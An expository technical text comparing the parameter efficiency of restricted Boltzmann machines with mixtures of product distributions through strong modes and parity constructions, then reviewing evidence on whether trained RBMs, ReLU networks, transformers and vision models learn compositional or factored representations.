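Two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. A mode is a string that is more probable than each of its neighbours. A strong mode is more probable than all of its neighbours combined.

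A product distribution has at most one mode, because only a string with the likelier value for every bit can be a mode. If a string has the less likely value for some bit, flipping that bit gives a more probable neighbour, and if the two values are equally likely, flipping it gives an equally probable one.

If a string x is not the mode of any component of a mixture, then in each component some neighbour of x is at least as probable as x. This neighbour may differ between components, but the total probability of x's neighbours includes all of them. When the components are weighted by their shares and added up, the neighbours together are therefore at least as probable as x, so x is not a strong mode. Every strong mode of the mixture must then be the mode of some component, and since each component has at most one mode, a mixture of k components has at most k strong modes. A mixture reaches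 this limit if each component puts all its probability on a different string and no two of these strings are neighbours.

The argument would fail for ordinary modes, because a mixture can have more of them than it has components. Montúfar and Morton give an example with four bits and two equally weighted components. In one component, the last two bits are always 0 and each of the first two is 0 with probability 0.6. In the other, the first two bits are always 1 and each of the last two is 1 with probability 0.6. The strings 0000 and 1111 are modes of the mixture, each with probability 0.18. The string 1100 is not the mode of either component, but it is a third mode of the mixture, because it gets 0.08 from each component and its total of 0.16 is more than the 0.12 of each of its neighbours. None of the three is a strong mode, because the neighbours' probabilities add up to 0.48 for 1100 and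 0.24 for each of the other two.

### Many peaks from few hidden units

The questionnaire with reworded questions already gives an RBM with exponentially many strong modes. A single hidden unit can model one pair of questions, with a weight of 2 to each visible unit, visible biases of −1 and a hidden bias of −2. When the hidden unit is off, both visible units receive a total input of −1, which favours 00. When it is on, both receive +1, which favours 11. The outcomes 00 and 11 have the same score. If the two weights and three biases grow in proportion, the probabilities of 00 and 11 each approach one half, and those of 01 and 10 approach zero.

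Ten copies of this small network, with no connections between them, make an RBM with 20 visible and 10 hidden units. In the limit, all 1,024 consistent questionnaires are equally likely. Any two differ in at least two bits, so no two are neighbours and all are strong modes. A mixture needs 1,024 components to match this, one type of respondent for every combination of the ten opinions, while the RBM needs only one hidden unit per opinion.

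This construction uses two visible units for every hidden unit, so it would prove the exact result only for m up to n/2. Montúfar and Morton reach 3n/4 with a block of four visible and three hidden units. This block produces the eight four-bit strings of even parity (an even number of ones). One working choice gives the first hidden unit weights of −1, 1, −1, −1 to the visible units, the second −1, −1, 1, −1 and the third −1, −1, −1, 1. The visible biases are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and each hidden bias is 1.

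For each hidden state, the total input to a visible unit is its bias plus its weights from the active hidden units. The unit is more likely to be 1 if this total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

| Hidden units that are on | Totals for the visible units | Most probable string |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1111 |
| first | 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1100 |
| second | 0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 | 1010 |
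| third | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 1001 |
| first and second | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0110 |
| first and third | −0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 | 0101 |
| second and third | −0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0011 |
| all three | −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0000 |

The eight hidden states produce the eight even strings, each exactly once. In every row, the combination of hidden state and string scores 3, which is the sum of the positive totals plus 1 for each hidden unit that is on. Any other combination scores at most 2.5. If we multiply all the weights and biases by s, each of the eight best combinations becomes at least e^(s/2) times as probable as any combination outside the eight. As s grows, the probability of each even string approaches one eighth.

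The proof works with finite weights. The even strings have about 80% of the total probability with s = 5 and about 98% with s = 10. At s = 5, each even string is already slightly more probable than its four neighbours combined. Because the strong modes exist at finite weights, any distribution close enough to this one has them too, so a mixture with fewer than eight components cannot approximate the RBM arbitrarily well.

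A smaller version with three visible and two hidden units doesn't exist. Its four hidden states would have to produce the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110. Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, traces the failure to how the components share parameters. Each hidden state gives every visible unit a total input, which must be negative to produce a 0 and positive to produce a 1. Because of the sharing, the totals for "both off" and "both on" always have the same sum as the totals for "only the first on" and "only the second on". Suppose "both off" produces 000 and "both on" produces 011. Both strings begin with 0, so the first entry of their sum is negative. The other two strings, 101 and 110, begin with 1, so the first entry of their sum is positive, and the two sums can't be equal. Every other way of assigning the four strings leads to the same contradiction in some bit.

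Seigal and Montúfar later proved that an RBM of this size represents the same distributions as a mixture of three product distributions, except in some limiting cases where certain strings have probability zero. Both models have 11 parameters, so there is no gap at this size.

### Slicing a cube

Finding blocks like these is also a problem about hyperplanes. Each visible unit defines a hyperplane in the space of hidden states, just as each hidden unit defined one in the space of inputs in the last section. The 2ᵐ hidden states are the corners of an m-dimensional cube, and a visible unit's hyperplane separates the corners where its total is positive from those where it is negative. With n visible units, each corner gets a string of n bits, one for each hyperplane, and each bit records which side of that hyperplane the corner is on.

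Two corners of the cube joined by an edge differ in one hidden unit, and the number of hyperplanes that slice the edge is the number of bits in which the strings they produce differ. Two strong modes cannot differ in only one bit, since each would have to be more probable than the other. So if all 2ᵐ hidden states are to produce different strong modes, every edge must be sliced by at least two hyperplanes.

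In the parity block, four planes slice a three-dimensional cube. The plane for the first visible unit separates the corners with at most one hidden unit on from the corners with two or three on. It passes through the centre of the cube at right angles to one of its long diagonals and slices six edges. The other three planes do the same for the other three diagonals, so together the four planes slice each of the twelve edges exactly twice. According to Montúfar and Morton, this is the only way four planes can slice every edge of a cube an even, non-zero number of times.

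A slicing can be turned into an RBM if the strings at different corners are never neighbours and the absolute values of the visible totals add up to the same number at every corner. In the table above, they always add up to 3. We can then choose the hidden biases to make all the strings equally probable.

The same geometry explains why the theorem leaves a range of values once m is above 3n/4. Adding one hidden unit and one visible unit would require five hyperplanes to slice each edge of the four-dimensional cube an even, non-zero number of times. The cube has 32 edges, so this would take at least 64 slices, but a hyperplane can slice at most 12 edges, so five make at most 60. For the five-dimensional cube, Montúfar and Morton checked by computer every combination of six hyperplanes through the centre and found none that meets the same condition, so an RBM with six visible and five hidden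 units can't have 32 strong modes. They also tried to train one to represent the 32 six-bit strings of even parity, from many starting points, and it never came close. They left open whether an RBM with eight visible and seven hidden units could have 128 strong modes.

### Multiplying the blocks

The last step of the proof puts several parity blocks side by side. Five blocks make an RBM with 20 visible and 15 hidden units. The weights between blocks are zero, so the blocks are independent and the probability of a 20-bit string is the product of the probabilities of its five four-bit parts. Each part can be any of the eight even strings. In the limit, that gives 8⁵ = 32,768 equally likely strings, any two of which differ in at least two bits. The RBM has 2¹⁵ strong modes, where 15 is the number of hidden units. A mixture with fewer than 2¹⁵ components can't have that many strong modes, and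 one with exactly 2¹⁵ components can reproduce the RBM, so k = 2¹⁵.

Finite weights are enough here as well. Each neighbour of one of these strings differs from it in only one block, so the neighbours' combined probability, relative to the string's, grows in proportion to the number of blocks. With s = 10, the neighbours that differ in a given block together have about 8% of the string's probability. With ten blocks, all the neighbours together have about 81%, so all 2³⁰ strings are strong modes. No weight or bias in this network is larger than 15.

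The parameter counts follow from the formulas nm + n + m and nk + k − 1, with k = 2ᵐ.

| Construction | Visible units | Hidden units | RBM parameters | Mixture components | Mixture parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parity block | 4 | 3 | 19 | 8 | 39 |
| 5 parity blocks | 20 | 15 | 335 | 32,768 | 688,127 |
| 10 parity blocks | 40 | 30 | 1,270 | 1,073,741,824 | about 44 billion |
| 10 question pairs | 20 | 10 | 230 | 1,024 | 21,503 |
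| 20 question pairs | 40 | 20 | 860 | 1,048,576 | about 43 million |

The RBM saves few parameters on a single block. It has 19, compared with 39 for the mixture, and a plain table of the 16 probabilities would need only 15. With five blocks, the mixture has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the RBM, and with ten blocks about 35 million times as many. The five-block mixture barely compresses the distribution, since it has about two-thirds as many parameters as the full table for 20 bits.

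The RBM counts also overstate how many parameters this construction needs, because they include the weights between blocks, which are all zero. Five blocks use only 95 of the 335 parameters, and ten blocks use 190 of the 1,270.

Montúfar and Morton describe the growth as exponential in the number of RBM parameters when the ratio of hidden to visible units is fixed. More precisely, the exponent is m, and an RBM with m = 3n/4 has roughly 4m²/3 parameters, so the size of the mixture is exponential in about the square root of the number of RBM parameters. The region count for hyperplanes grows at the same rate.

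In a parity block, the first hidden unit is on for 1100, 0110, 0101 and 0000, which have no obvious property in common, so the block's three units form a dense code for its eight strings. In the questionnaire, each hidden unit stands for one opinion, so every unit is a localist feature. The mixture needs 2ᵐ components in both constructions, so the theorem, like the region count, holds whether or not individual units have a meaning.

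## What the exponential gap depends on

Montúfar and Morton's theorem compares two models, a mixture of product distributions and an RBM. The premise that local codes need exponentially more parameters is broader, so whether the theorem supports that premise depends on which feature of the mixture makes it need so many parameters.

### Modelling the blocks separately

The parity blocks in the proof are independent, so a modeller who knows which bits belong to each block can give each one its own eight-component mixture, with 39 parameters. Ten such mixtures use 390 parameters, while a single mixture over all 40 bits needs about 44 billion. This comparison follows from Montúfar and Morton's parameter counts, though they do not make it.

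| Distribution | RBM without the zero weights | One small mixture per block | One table per block | One joint mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 parity blocks | 95 | 195 | 75 | 688,127 |
| 10 parity blocks | 190 | 390 | 150 | about 44 billion |
| 10 question pairs | 50 | 50 | 30 | 21,503 |
| 20 question pairs | 100 | 100 | 60 | about 43 million |

The ten small mixtures have 80 components in total. Each component stands for one string in one block, such as 1100 in the third block, and ten are active at a time. They form a compositional code in which every unit is a localist feature. This code has about twice as many parameters as the RBM, whose units form a dense code, while the joint mixture has about 230 million times as many as the RBM. Nearly all of the joint mixture's extra parameters therefore come from giving each combination of block strings its own unit. Giving each unit one meaning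 only about doubles the number of parameters, and it adds none for the question pairs, because an RBM with one hidden unit is the same model as a mixture with two components. A table of probabilities for each block, which is as local as a model can be, has fewer parameters than either the RBM or the small mixtures.

The small mixtures have one advantage, which is that their designer specifies which bits belong together. A full RBM connects every visible unit to every hidden unit and could learn the grouping itself. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁷ ways to divide 40 bits into ten groups of four, so finding the right one could be hard, even though specifying it takes only 92 bits. Whether networks find such groupings in training is an empirical question.

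The joint mixture needs many parameters only if many combinations occur. Suppose the respondents to the questionnaire with ten question pairs held only 20 of the 1,024 possible combinations of opinions. A mixture with 20 components and 419 parameters would then be enough. Montúfar and Morton note that an RBM with m hidden units can represent any distribution confined to m + 1 strings, so an RBM with 19 hidden units, which also has 419 parameters, would be enough too.

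### Parity over the whole string

Independent blocks simplify the proof, but a gap can also arise without them. One example is the uniform distribution over 40-bit strings with an even number of ones. These bits can't be split into independent groups, because the parity of one group determines the parity of the rest. There are 2³⁹ such strings and no two differ in just one bit, so all of them are strong modes. A mixture therefore needs 2³⁹ components, which have about 22.5 trillion parameters in total.

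*On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Martens, Chattopadhyay et al., 2013) proves that an RBM with n² + 1 hidden units can approximate this distribution over n-bit strings arbitrarily closely. The same holds for any distribution where a string's probability depends only on how many ones it contains. For 40 bits, that means 1,601 hidden units and 65,681 parameters.

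The construction by Martens and colleagues works with the logarithm of the probability. In the RBM formula, a hidden unit with total input t contributes log(1 + eᵗ), which is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative. The construction combines n groups of n hidden units. Each group has a chosen cutoff c and adds γX(c − X) to the log-probability if X, the number of ones in the string, is below c, and nothing otherwise. The factor γ sets the size of the contribution. Groups with different cutoffs add up to a function that can zigzag between even and odd values of X, and the one remaining hidden unit handles X = 0.

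One way to build such a group is to make its ith unit active only when bit i is 1 and fewer than e bits are 1. If X is below e, X of these units are active, and each can add γ(e − X). A person can therefore state each unit's activation condition in a sentence.

### How fast the gap grows

A mixture with k components has roughly k/(m + 1) times as many parameters as an RBM with m hidden units, and the theorem gives the required size of k. When m = 3n/4, the exponent log₂ k grows as √P, where P is the RBM's parameter count. No other choice of m and n for a full RBM makes the exponent grow faster, because it can't exceed either m or n − 1, and the smaller of m and n is always less than √(P + 1).

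For example, an RBM with 100 visible and 100 hidden units has 10,200 parameters, and k is between 2⁷⁵ and 2⁹⁹. With 200 of each, it has 40,400 parameters, and k is between 2¹⁵⁰ and 2¹⁹⁹.

The exponent grows in proportion to the parameter count only if the zero weights between blocks are left out. Each parity block then adds 19 parameters and multiplies the required number of mixture components by eight. About 10,200 parameters are enough for 536 blocks, which a joint mixture needs 2¹⁶⁰⁸ components to represent. So the claim that the mixture is exponential in the number of parameters is literally true of a family of models whose independent parts are already wired separately.

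The theorem also fixes the ratio of hidden to visible units, and without that condition the gap stops growing. If m stays at 10 while n increases, k stays at 1,024 and the mixture never has more than about 93 times as many parameters as the RBM. If n stays fixed while m increases, the mixture eventually needs no more parameters than the RBM, since 2ⁿ⁻¹ components can represent any distribution over n bits. An RBM with 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 hidden units can too, and it has the same number of parameters as that mixture.

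Some smaller RBMs can also represent every distribution, but they can't be much smaller. Montúfar points out that such an RBM needs at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) − 1 hidden units, because 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities can vary freely. For 20 bits, this is about 50,000 hidden units. A distribution picked at random will usually have no compact description in either model, so the RBM's advantage applies to special distributions that suit it.

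### What a small RBM cannot represent

Some distributions suit the mixture better. An RBM with n visible and m hidden units has as many parameters as a mixture with m + 1 components, but Montúfar and Morton show that when m is between 3 and n/2, the RBM cannot represent every distribution that the mixture can. For instance, an RBM with 20 visible and 10 hidden units and a mixture with 11 components each have 230 parameters, but the RBM can represent almost none of the mixture's distributions.

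The proof uses a matrix of the probabilities, with a row for each set of answers to the first question in every pair and a column for each set of answers to the second. Consistent respondents produce non-zero entries only on the diagonal, so the matrix has rank 2ᵐ (the number of independent rows). A product distribution gives a matrix of rank one, so a mixture of m + 1 of them has rank at most m + 1. The mixtures therefore satisfy certain polynomial equations that at least one RBM distribution violates. In a smoothly parameterized family like the RBM's, such an equation fails for almost all distributions if it fails for one, so the two models overlap only in a set of lower dimension.

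This result is weaker than the main theorem because it shows only that an RBM of equal size is too small for most of these mixtures, not that the RBM must be exponentially larger. An RBM can represent a mixture of m + 1 components if each component fixes certain bits and no two components can produce the same string. The difficulty arises when components overlap. In 2018 Montúfar listed the size of the largest mixture inside an RBM as an open problem.

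Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q the model's, the divergence is the average of log₂(p(x)/q(x)) over strings drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it equals the number of extra bits per string, on average, needed to compress data from p with a code designed for q.

The smallest interesting case has three visible and two hidden units, where the RBM and the mixture of three components are nearly the same model. Seigal and Montúfar showed that a distribution that gives every string positive probability is in the model exactly when at least one pair of bits has a correlation that doesn't change sign when the third bit changes. Even parity fails this test for every pair, because two bits agree when the third is 0 and disagree when it is 1. They estimate by simulation that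 75.3% of all distributions over three bits pass, so the model's 11 parameters don't cover a seven-dimensional space. The even and odd parity distributions are the farthest from the model, each half a bit from the nearest distribution in it.

An RBM with six visible and five hidden units is also too small to represent parity, by the cube-slicing argument. The best one that Montúfar and Morton could train was 0.6309 bits away from the uniform distribution on the 32 even strings. A model that gives all 64 strings the same probability is one bit away, so the five hidden units reduced the distance by little more than a third.

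RBMs cannot represent some other distributions even when the number of hidden units may grow as any polynomial in n. Martens and colleagues gave the first example, which takes only one more operation to compute than parity. *Going deep, reaching further* (Reinhart and De les Coves, 2026) identifies it as the inner product modulo 2, which is the parity of the number of positions at which the first and second halves of the string both have a 1. If the string's probability depends on this parity, an RBM needs exponentially many hidden units, unless its weights are allowed to be more than exponentially large. Yet the quantity is easy to describe with nameable parts. One unit for each position could detect that both halves have a 1 there, and a second stage, which the RBM lacks, could take the parity of those units.

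Reinhart and De les Coves prove a more general separation between RBMs and deep Boltzmann machines, which have additional layers of hidden units. In an RBM the hidden units do not interact, so the relative probability of two strings is quick to compute, one hidden unit at a time. A small RBM therefore can't represent a distribution whose relative probabilities are hard to compute.

In one constructed distribution, each string describes a network of interacting units, and the string's probability is proportional to that network's normalising constant Z. A deep machine can include the described network among its hidden units, so summing over their states gives Z. An RBM of polynomial size can't approximate the distribution to high relative accuracy unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, similar in spirit to P ≠ NP, is false.

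A mixture can need exponentially more parameters than an RBM for the same task, and an RBM can need far more than a deeper model. The RBM and the deeper model both use distributed codes, so knowing that a model's code is distributed is not enough to determine how many parameters a task requires.

### Allowing for error

Researchers who inspect trained networks rarely need an exact representation, so the exponential gap would matter much less to them if it vanished when a small error was allowed. General bounds on approximation error do not settle whether it does. *Expressive Power and Approximation Errors of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2011) proves that when m + 1 is a power of two, every distribution over n bits is within n − 1 − log₂(m + 1) bits of some RBM with m hidden units. With 20 visible and 15 hidden units, this bound is 15 bits. Lowering it to 2 bits would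 take 131,071 hidden units, which would give the RBM more parameters than the full table of probabilities.

The paper also states the formula for other values of m, but its results for those values are slightly too low. For three visible and two hidden units it gives 0.42 bits, while the exact maximum is 0.5 bits, which the corrected formula in Montúfar's review gives. The review also reports that the average error for randomly chosen distributions is much lower than the worst case.

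The proof cuts the set of strings into m + 1 parts by fixing some of the bits, and gives each part its own product distribution. With 16 parts, four bits are fixed and 16 are free, and the best product distribution over 16 bits is never more than 15 bits off. The result is a mixture in which exactly one component can produce each string, so it is a one-hot code. An ordinary mixture with 16 components has the same guarantee and the same 335 parameters as the RBM. *Maximal Information Divergence from Statistical Models defined by Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2013) reviews worst-case results for both kinds of model and for deeper networks.

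A guarantee about the best RBM also may not hold for the one that training finds. In their 2011 experiments, Montúfar and colleagues trained small RBMs on parity over three and four bits, from 500 or 1,000 random starting points for each number of hidden units. The trained RBMs were often no better than the uniform distribution.

The gap remains exponential if we allow the mixture a small error in approximating the parity-block distribution. This follows from the limit on strong modes by a short calculation that Montúfar and Morton do not make. Suppose a mixture gives every set of strings a probability within d of its true value. The strings with an odd block have true probability zero, so the mixture gives them at most d in total. An even string that is not a strong mode of the mixture is no more probable than its neighbours combined, and each of those neighbours is next to only four even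 strings. The mixture therefore gives the even strings that are not strong modes a total probability of at most 4d, so their true probability is at most 5d. The remaining even strings are strong modes, and each needs its own component, so the mixture has at least (1 − 5d)·2ᵐ components. For ten blocks and an error of 0.1, that is still about 537 million.

This bound says nothing once d reaches 0.2, but a similar calculation with the divergence covers larger errors. Suppose there are b blocks and the mixture is D bits away from the true distribution. Label each string with the component that produced it. Let I be the number of bits of information that the label carries about the whole string, and let S be the sum of what it carries about each bit separately. Components that are product distributions can't express the parity of a block, which costs one bit per block unless the label supplies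 the missing information. This gives

D ≥ b + I − S.

Any three bits of a block are independent of one another, so I is at least as large as the label's information about three bits of every block, added up bit by bit. Averaging over the choice of the three gives I ≥ 3S/4, and hence D ≥ b − I/3. A label with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so

k ≥ 8ᵇ⁻ᴰ.

When D is a whole number, a mixture can reach this limit by modelling b − D blocks exactly and treating the bits of the other D as fair coin tosses. With ten blocks, allowing an error of one bit reduces the number of components from about 1.07 billion to 134 million. Allowing five bits reduces it to 32,768, and allowing ten reduces it to a single component, the uniform distribution. The gap therefore remains exponential as long as the permitted error is a fixed fraction of a bit per block. The ten separate mixtures represent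 the distribution exactly with 80 components in all.

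## Whether trained networks represent independent parts separately

The argument's second premise is that trained networks use distributed codes in the sense the proof requires. This has to be measured, because a network that could use exponentially many patterns may not do so after training. Compositional and dense codes both save parameters, so the premise would be false only if networks learned one-hot codes. Experiments on trained networks have found almost no evidence of one-hot codes, but their results differ on how compositional the learned codes are, which matters more for interpretability.

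### Prototypes and strokes in trained RBMs

An RBM can behave like a mixture if one hidden unit at a time dominates the whole string. In *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana and Monasson (2016) used statistical physics to work out when this happens in RBMs with random weights, and found three regimes. In the prototype regime, one hidden unit is strongly active and the visible units reproduce its pattern of weights, which amounts to a one-hot code. In the compositional regime, many hidden units are strongly active and each contributes a piece of the string. In the "spin-glass" regime, all hidden units are weakly active and no unit's activity means much on its own, as in a dense code.

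The compositional regime requires most weights to be close to zero, so that each hidden unit affects only a small part of the visible layer, and the others to be large enough to fix the visible units firmly. Hidden units also need thresholds that keep them inactive when their input is weak. Otherwise, the small accidental inputs to a large hidden layer add up to noise that hides the real features. The visible biases must be moderate, since strong ones tend to produce the prototype regime and weak ones the spin-glass regime.

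Ordinary training produced sparse, strong weights even though nothing in the procedure required them. Tubiana and Monasson trained an RBM with 784 visible units and 400 hidden rectifiers on images of handwritten digits, and the proportion of weights that mattered fell to about a tenth. When the network generated a digit, about 240 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active. To count the strongly active units, they cubed the activations, squared the sum of the cubes and divided by the sum of the squared cubes. The result is k when k units are equally active and the rest are silent, and weakly active units barely affect it.

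Each hidden unit had learned something like a pen stroke in one part of the image. Different combinations of strokes gave different versions of a digit, including many that were not in the training images but closely matched images held back for testing. Exchanging a few strokes changed the image slightly, and a series of exchanges could turn one digit into another through ambiguous shapes. The theory also predicted that the number of strongly active units would be inversely proportional to the fraction of non-zero weights. This held well for RBMs trained with different penalties on their weights.

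This is good evidence for a compositional code. Each unit contributes the same stroke whatever else is active, so it is a localist feature, although a stroke at one position is not a concept most people would name. The RBMs in the parameter proof have on/off hidden units instead of rectifiers, but Tubiana and Monasson report no qualitative difference in simulations with on/off units.

### Regions in trained rectifier networks

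The maximum number of regions in a deep rectifier (ReLU) network grows exponentially with depth, but networks trained in the ordinary way do not come close to that maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted regions before, during and after training. One of their networks had two inputs and three layers of 32 units. A network of this shape could make about 35 million regions by folding, because the first two layers can produce 65,536 copies of a square and the last can cut each copy into 529 parts. Hanin and Rolnick predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for random starting weights, and their networks started near that number.

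Hanin and Rolnick then trained the networks to memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane, a task for which extra regions should be useful. The number of regions rose, but only by a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the size of the starting weights made little difference. Results were similar for networks trained on handwritten digits, where they counted the regions in planes through the space of images.

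Hanin and Rolnick's explanation is that a later unit adds many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. To do this, its total input must cross its threshold many times, which requires either very large weights or precise coordination between the earlier units. Random weights provide neither, and training rarely produces them. For random weights, they prove that the average number of regions in a given volume is at most on the order of the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth.

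Ninety-six straight lines divide a plane into at most 4,657 regions, so the deep network has about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of units. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) also estimates that depth adds relatively few regions. At a width of 128 units, going from two layers to four raises the average estimate from about 4,400 regions to 7,060, while the theoretical upper bound rises from 66 million to 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

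A one-hot code with 96 units would have only 96 regions, so these networks use combinations of units. Their advantage over a one-hot code also grows with the input's dimension, as it does for hyperplanes. Networks with 96 units had about 96 regions along a line and several thousand in a plane. Nobody can count all the regions for an input with hundreds of dimensions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that, under most definitions of a region, even an approximate count is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist.

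Later work has looked at linear regions close to the training data. Humayun and colleagues found that the number of these regions drops sharply late in training, and Patel and Montúfar (2024) found the same in similar experiments, reported in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They also prove that networks have fewer region boundaries near the data when their activations vary in fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions a network uses may therefore be a better guide to its code than the number of regions, which also can't be used to tell a compositional code from a dense one.

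### The factored-representation hypothesis

The most direct test measures how many dimensions a network uses when its data come from several independent parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran this test on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols called tokens and predicts the next one. At each position in the sequence, every layer adds its results to an activation vector called the residual stream.

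The data come from hidden processes, each of which moves at random between a few states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is track a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and use that to predict what comes next. For a process with three states, the three probabilities sum to one, so the belief varies in two dimensions.

A network can track several simultaneous processes with a joint representation, which keeps a probability for every combination of states, or a factored representation, which keeps a separate belief for each process in its own subspace of the activation vector. Suppose two processes have two states each, and the probability of the first state is 0.7 for one process and 0.2 for the other. If the beliefs are independent, the four combinations have probabilities 0.14, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.24. A joint representation of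 such beliefs varies in three dimensions, even though 0.7 and 0.2 are enough to calculate all four probabilities.

For N processes with three states each, the joint representation varies in 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one in 2N. The joint representation is like a one-hot code in having a dimension for each combination, but a belief can spread over many combinations at once. The factored representation is like a compositional code, except that each part gets a plane instead of a single direction.

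Shai and colleagues predict that transformers tend to place the parts of their world in separate subspaces at right angles to each other, even when a representation with more dimensions would be more accurate. They call this the factored world hypothesis.

#### Five hidden parts

In the main experiment, five processes each emitted a symbol at every step. Three of them had three possible symbols and two had four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination became a single token with an arbitrary number, so nothing in the data showed that a token such as 347 had five components. The belief about each process varied in two dimensions. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10.

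The transformer had four layers and an activation vector of 120 numbers. About 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations before training, and 11 did after training. The factored prediction is 10 and the joint prediction is 135, which is lower than 242 because some of the joint dimensions vary very little. A vector of 120 numbers cannot hold 135 dimensions, but transformers with vectors of 480 numbers gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain the factoring.

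Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the activations. To test whether the beliefs occupied separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time, held the other four fixed, and recorded which dimensions changed. The five sets had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. The two main dimensions of each process were nearly orthogonal to those of every other process. The separation was already present in the vectors the network assigns to individual tokens, before its first layer.

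Factoring also appeared when the processes depended on one another. In one experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which symbols from earlier processes changed the rules for later ones. The states were correlated overall, but an observer who had seen the tokens could still track each process separately without losing information. The activations needed 10 dimensions.

#### Factoring when it costs accuracy

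Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens at random so that a factored representation would lose information. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, so its beliefs about the different processes become linked, and a factored representation can't express these links. For example, if a token contains a symbol that is very unlikely for one process, the token is probably noise, so the observer should also give less weight to what it suggests about the other four.

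The transformers' representations nevertheless shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even when noise replaced half of the tokens. They stayed at that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly gained dimensions and the predictions improved. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring and move away from it only when continued training favors a more accurate representation. Alternatively, training may find the factored part of the solution first because it brings the largest early gains.

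The output stage of a transformer probably contributes to this preference. It gives each possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If several subspaces each add something to the score, their contributions multiply in the probability, just as the experts in an RBM do. With five independent processes, the correct score is a sum of one term per process, and the scores for all 432 tokens vary in at most 12 dimensions. A factored activation vector therefore suits this stage well. Language models usually have the same kind of output stage, which should favor factored representations in them too.

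Shai and colleagues also ran the experiment on two older types of network that read a sequence one step at a time, with less clear-cut results. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs spread their activity over more dimensions than the factored prediction even at 32 units. All of these networks were still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

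These are small networks, and their designers built the independent parts into the data. But a joint representation soon becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. With twenty parts of three states each, it would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, while a factored representation would need 40. A large language model can't give every combination of facts about a text its own dimension, so the realistic alternatives to factoring are denser codes or codes that ignore some of the parts.

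### Tests on language and vision models

Language models track beliefs about hidden processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences of letters from 40 such processes. At the best layer, linear readouts of the activations accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variance in the correct beliefs. Substituting an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, so the models appear to use this information. But each sequence came from a single process, so the experiment can't distinguish a factored representation from a joint one.

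Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested ten models with roughly one to seven billion parameters for factoring. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. At the end of each sentence, they used one linear readout of a middle layer to predict how many sentences had passed since the last language switch, and another to predict how many had passed since the last topic change. Each prediction had three possible values.

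The average activations for the three answers are three points, which define a plane. Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed this plane from the activations, trained a new readout on what remained and tested it on other documents.

| Readout | Accuracy with nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences since language switch | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Sentences since topic change | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

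Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Removing a readout's own plane therefore eliminated 84% of the accuracy above that level for language and 57% for topic, while removing the other plane eliminated 1.6% and 2.8%. The topic result is weaker evidence because that readout was not much better than guessing before any removal.

The separation was only approximate. The smaller angle between the two planes averaged 54 degrees, compared with about 80 for unrelated planes, and a readout restricted to one plane could recover some information about the other timer. Zhang and Marin-Llobet also compared the average activations for the nine combinations of timer values. On average, adding a separate contribution for each timer accounted for about 90% of the variance between them, compared with about half if each combination had its own unrelated direction, as in a one-hot code. The code for the two timers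 is therefore mostly compositional.

It is less clear whether the models use these planes. Moving an activation within a plane changed the readout's answer to the intended one 94% of the time. But when Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved the language timer from 1 to 2, the models did not become consistently more likely to continue in either English or German. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the output. The planes meet the first condition, but this test showed no sign that they meet the second.

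Results from vision models are similar. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied three families of models that turn images into vectors (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO). Each vector was partly a sum of one component per concept, and the components for different concepts were nearly at right angles. Models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations of concepts. Uselis and colleagues also prove that, under standard training and certain conditions on what counts as generalising, a model must have this structure to handle new combinations. If those conditions hold, a network that generalises in the way Bengio described needs a compositional code, not just any distributed one.

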